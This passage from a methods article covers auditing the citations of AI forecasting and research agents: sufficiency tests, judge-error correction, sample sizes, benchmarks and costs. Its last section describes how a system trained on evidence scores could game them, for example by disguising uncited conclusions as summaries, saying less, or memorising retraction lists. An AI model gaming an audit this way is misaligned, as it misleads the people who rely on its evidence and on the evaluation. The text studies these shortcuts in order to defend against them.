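Replacing the passages with others of equal length on the same subject can show whether the content of the sources made the difference. Giving the reader fewer passages is a poor control because the reader may react to the shorter input, a shortcut that *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) warns about. The subject should match because, in one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appeared in a passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993.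 The score fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

The sufficiency test should come after the checks on each source, because a retracted trial would mislead a second forecaster as much as the first. The test can also miss selective citation, since a reader who never sees the unfavourable trials may well agree with the forecast. To detect this, the evaluator can give another reader everything the system retrieved. If that reader's forecast is 60% instead of 78%, the system probably left out evidence against its own forecast. Neither version shows whether the system used the sources it cited, which the removal test checks.

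Nobody appears to have published exactly this test by early December 2026, but several experiments come close. The closest is in *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a forecasting agent trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment had models without search forecast from the articles the agent had retrieved, from those its untrained base model had retrieved, and from the question alone. It used GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as independent readers. But the readers saw everything retrieved, not just the cited sources, and the main measure was the Brier score. A sufficiency test would limit the readers to the cited articles and compare their probabilities with the original forecasts.

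A weak reader may disagree with a forecast even when the sources justify it. In the *AlphaBet* experiment, the trained agent's Brier score was 0.058 to 0.060 better than the base model's when both had the same articles, and 0.035 better when both had only the question. The trained agent apparently got more out of the same evidence. Using several readers, including one at least as capable as the original system, would reduce the risk of mistaking a reader's weakness for bad evidence.

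*rTaste* (2026) ran a related comparison with research agents that designed experiments and forecast events in them. An outside model made its own forecasts from only the original research paper and the agents' registered plans, without the agents' reading and searches. Its Brier score differed from the agents' by 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.009, so the extra reading had no measurable benefit. However, similar scores don't imply similar forecasts, because two forecasters can disagree on every question and still have the same average error.

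*RAP* (2026) tests predictions about research attention. It uses software to calculate the answer implied by the papers an agent has retrieved, then compares that answer with the agent's judgment. The papers contained a useful signal that the agent's final judgment didn't fully recover. This approach avoids the problem of a weak reader, but it works only where a formula can turn the sources into an answer.

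### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model usually has to do most of the support checking, and it will make mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad citations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good citations it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of error with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

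$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 14% of citations:

$$\frac{0.14 + 0.95 - 1}{0.85 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.09}{0.80} \approx 11\%$$

Out of 1,000 citations, about 112 would be bad, and the judge would flag about 96 of them. It would also flag about 44 of the 888 good ones, for a total of 140 flags. Nearly a third of the flags would be false alarms. The formula corrects the overall rate but can't identify which flags are wrong, so a person should check any flagged source that would decide whether an answer counts as soundly supported.

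The correction matters most when bad citations are rare. If the same judge flags 6% of citations, the estimated true rate is about 1%. If it flags fewer than 5%, the formula gives a negative number, which means false alarms alone could explain the flags. A database lookup is better than a judge for checking whether a paper exists or has been retracted.

The evaluator also has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, by having people label some citations. Ignoring a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues add, the variance of the corrected rate $\theta$ is

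$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

where *f* is the flagged rate among *n* citations, *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity, and people have labelled $m_0$ good citations and $m_1$ bad ones. With 1,000 citations and 100 human labels of each kind, the estimate of 11% has a margin of about 5.5 points either way. Someone who ignored the judge's errors would report 14% with a margin of about 2 points, a more precise figure for the wrong quantity.

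Most of the 5.5-point margin comes from uncertainty about specificity, because nearly all the citations are good. Labelling 166 good citations and 34 bad ones would reduce the margin to 4.9 points with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups.

A judge's error rates can also differ from one system to another. If a second system writes longer claims, which the judge wrongly flags more often, the judge's specificity might drop to 90%. The same 14% flagged rate would then imply a true rate of about 5%, not 11%.

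Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy on biology questions differed sharply between models. Its Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying the same correction to both models could produce a confident ranking with the worse model first. In some of Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction gave worse comparisons than no correction at all. An evaluator comparing two products should therefore have people label citations from both, even though that doubles the work.

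Accuracy on a standard test can't replace these labels, because it can vary by subject. The claim checker that Zhan and colleagues built for DeepHalluBench was right 95.2% of the time on a general fact-checking test but 87.3% on a scientific one, and medical citations may be harder still.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the evaluator plants 15 retracted papers and the system warns about all of them. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

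$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 18\%$$

A system that misses almost one retraction in five could still get a perfect result on 15 papers. One failure in 15 would raise the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate to about 28%. The evaluator needs 59 papers without a failure to bring that limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

People who test AI models for harmful outputs have the same difficulty with rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get through a 313-prompt test without failing 73% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to false alarms from software that detects AI writing. It takes 2,995 cases without a false alarm to bring the upper limit on the false-alarm rate below one in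 1,000. The paper also warns that the formula fails if the cases share an author or if the tester looks at the results to decide when to stop. Fifteen retracted papers by Joachim Boldt would therefore count as fewer than 15 independent cases, since a system might recognise his name.

Citations from the same answer aren't independent either. If *n* citations come in answers of *k* citations each, and the correlation between errors in the same answer is $\rho$, the sample is worth about

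$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent citations. With 2,000 citations in 200 answers and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 714. Khan and Bhuyan dealt with this by resampling whole questions when they calculated their intervals. They had also written down their main measure and planned comparisons before scoring anything, which prevented them from choosing the most striking of several results afterwards.

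The joint rate also needs a confidence interval. With 200 independent answers, the 50% rate of right and soundly supported answers has a margin of error of about 7 points. That is small enough to distinguish it from the 80% accuracy, but not from another system's joint rate of 55%.

### Which benchmarks already score evidence

Few forecasting benchmarks do. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists 25 of them with their main measures, and only one, WorldReasoner, includes evidence. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, give a system a past question, a simulated date and a collection of articles from before that date. After the real outcome, other AI agents gather articles that explain it and build a timeline of the events that led to it. The benchmark then reports three separate results: how good the forecast was, how many of the important events the system identified, and

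$$\text{source precision} = \frac{\text{cited sources that appear in the later collection}}{\text{all cited sources}}$$

In ordinary search, source precision was 63.7% for correct forecasts and 61.5% for incorrect ones, so whether a forecast was right was almost no guide to the quality of its sources. The gap was larger, 62.6% against 48.0%, when the system also had to draw a graph of causes. But drawing the graph didn't improve accuracy, which was 64.4% with it and 68.8% without.

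Source precision measures relevance in hindsight, so an article can appear in the later collection without supporting the claim that cites it. A careful system may also cite good evidence for an outcome that didn't happen, and a collection built to explain the actual outcome may omit that evidence. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching can miss a different article with the same facts. The timelines also contain errors. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the 492 events they examined and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't match.

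*TFRBench* (2026) scores both reasoning and accuracy, but on series of numbers rather than cited documents. Forecast-Dojo, by Ye and colleagues, has most of the materials for an evidence audit, including 18.8 million dated articles and optional logs of what each system did, but its measures concern only the outcome. Ye and colleagues check whether the articles contain enough evidence for an informed forecast, but only to decide which questions to keep.

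Benchmarks for research assistants are further along. Zhan and colleagues compare DeepHalluBench, which checks for unsupported claims and examines the trajectory, with 11 other benchmarks. Eight of those check for unsupported claims to some extent, and two examine the trajectory. *CompareDR* (2026), from November, gives separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The judge may use additional sources for the second verdict but not the first. A true claim with a bad citation therefore passes the fact check and fails the citation check, which is the distinction needed for the joint table.

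None of these benchmarks appears to check for retractions or to remove sources and rerun the system. A retraction check would be easier to add, since it needs only the cited papers' identifiers. Removal tests need access to the system and a much larger budget.

### Cost and hidden trajectories

Suppose each of the 200 questions comes with five sources, and the evaluator runs every version of the input three times. Removing one source at a time takes

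$$200 \times (5+1) \times 3 = 3{,}600 \text{ runs}$$

Limiting the test to 50 questions and the two most important sources in each reduces this to 450. The number of checks in a trajectory audit depends on how much text the agent produces. The 20 trajectories that people checked for Zhan and colleagues contained about 8,800 claims, actions and other units, or about 440 each, so auditing 50 would mean about 22,000 checks. Zhan and colleagues reduce the cost of checking claims by using a small model first and sending only the harder cases to a large one.

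Some tests are inexpensive. Khan and Bhuyan scored 36,690 cases of their planting test with small models on Kaggle, a website that offers free computing power. But evaluators will find little in the literature to help them plan a budget. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers. Eight of the papers were about agents, and none of those eight reported the cost of running the models.

Commercial products are harder to evaluate because outsiders see only the steps that a product displays. An outside evaluator can still check whether the cited sources exist, support the claims, have been retracted and provide enough evidence for the answer, because those tests need only the answer and its sources. If the product accepts uploaded files and lets users turn off web search, the evaluator can also remove or plant documents. The results may not apply to open search, where the product chooses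 its own sources. Planting false pages on the public web would be more realistic, but it could mislead other people.

Even a full log may not show what an agent relied on. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) describes an agent that read a bill and then paid the account number on it. The log gave the basis for the payment as "in-3". Another model had to identify that record, once with a table linking labels to records and once without. It correctly named the bill both times, but without the table its answer was only a good guess rather than a finding, because nothing in the log connected "in-3" to the bill. Developers could prevent this by giving every retrieved passage a permanent identifier and keeping the table with the log.

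### Web pages that change

A page can change or disappear between the answer and the audit, so the evaluator should save each page when the system reads it and judge the citation against that copy. A second check against the current page shows what a reader would find today. If neither copy is available, the result should be "unknown". *CompareDR* similarly doesn't count failure to obtain a source as contradicting the claim. The evaluator should also check whether the source was retracted when the system read it and whether it is retracted now.

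For tests on past events, a frozen collection of articles avoids most of these changes. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million saved news articles because its developers found problems with search services' date filters. However, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that agents can find only what the benchmark's creators chose to collect. A system might cite a weak source because the better one isn't there. Xu and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well results from such replays agree with live performance. A sensible compromise is to compare systems on the frozen collection and repeat a smaller set of questions on the live web.

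### Systems trained to pass the audit

Systems trained on an evidence score may learn to raise it without citing better evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC* trains research agents with rewards based on the evidence behind an answer, so such scores are already close to becoming training targets. Under its published instructions for judging citations, a factual claim without a citation scores zero for recall, but a sentence that only summarises claims already cited doesn't need a citation. A system could therefore learn to put its boldest conclusions in sentences that look like summaries, though there is no evidence that the agents trained this way do so.

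A system could take other shortcuts. It can improve its support rate by making fewer claims, or by citing safe textbook facts and leaving the difficult conclusion uncited. It can pass a sufficiency test by citing a news story that quotes the current market price, which the second forecaster can copy. It might also memorise a public list of retracted papers without learning to look up new retractions.

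Evaluators can make these tests harder to game. Reporting the number of claims and the share of questions answered would expose a system that says less to score better. In the sufficiency test, the evaluator can remove quoted forecasts and market prices from the sources and see whether the two forecasters still agree. The retracted papers should change with every round and include some from the past few months. The judge should differ from any model used in training, because a system can learn which errors a particular judge misses.

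Some training to the test would be welcome. The simplest way to pass an existence check is to look up every reference before citing it, and a system that learned to do that would be more useful. To tell this kind of improvement from a trick, evaluators can keep a second set of questions private, with different wording and different kinds of planted material. If a new version gains 20 points on the public set and 2 on the private one, most of the improvement is probably specific to the public set.
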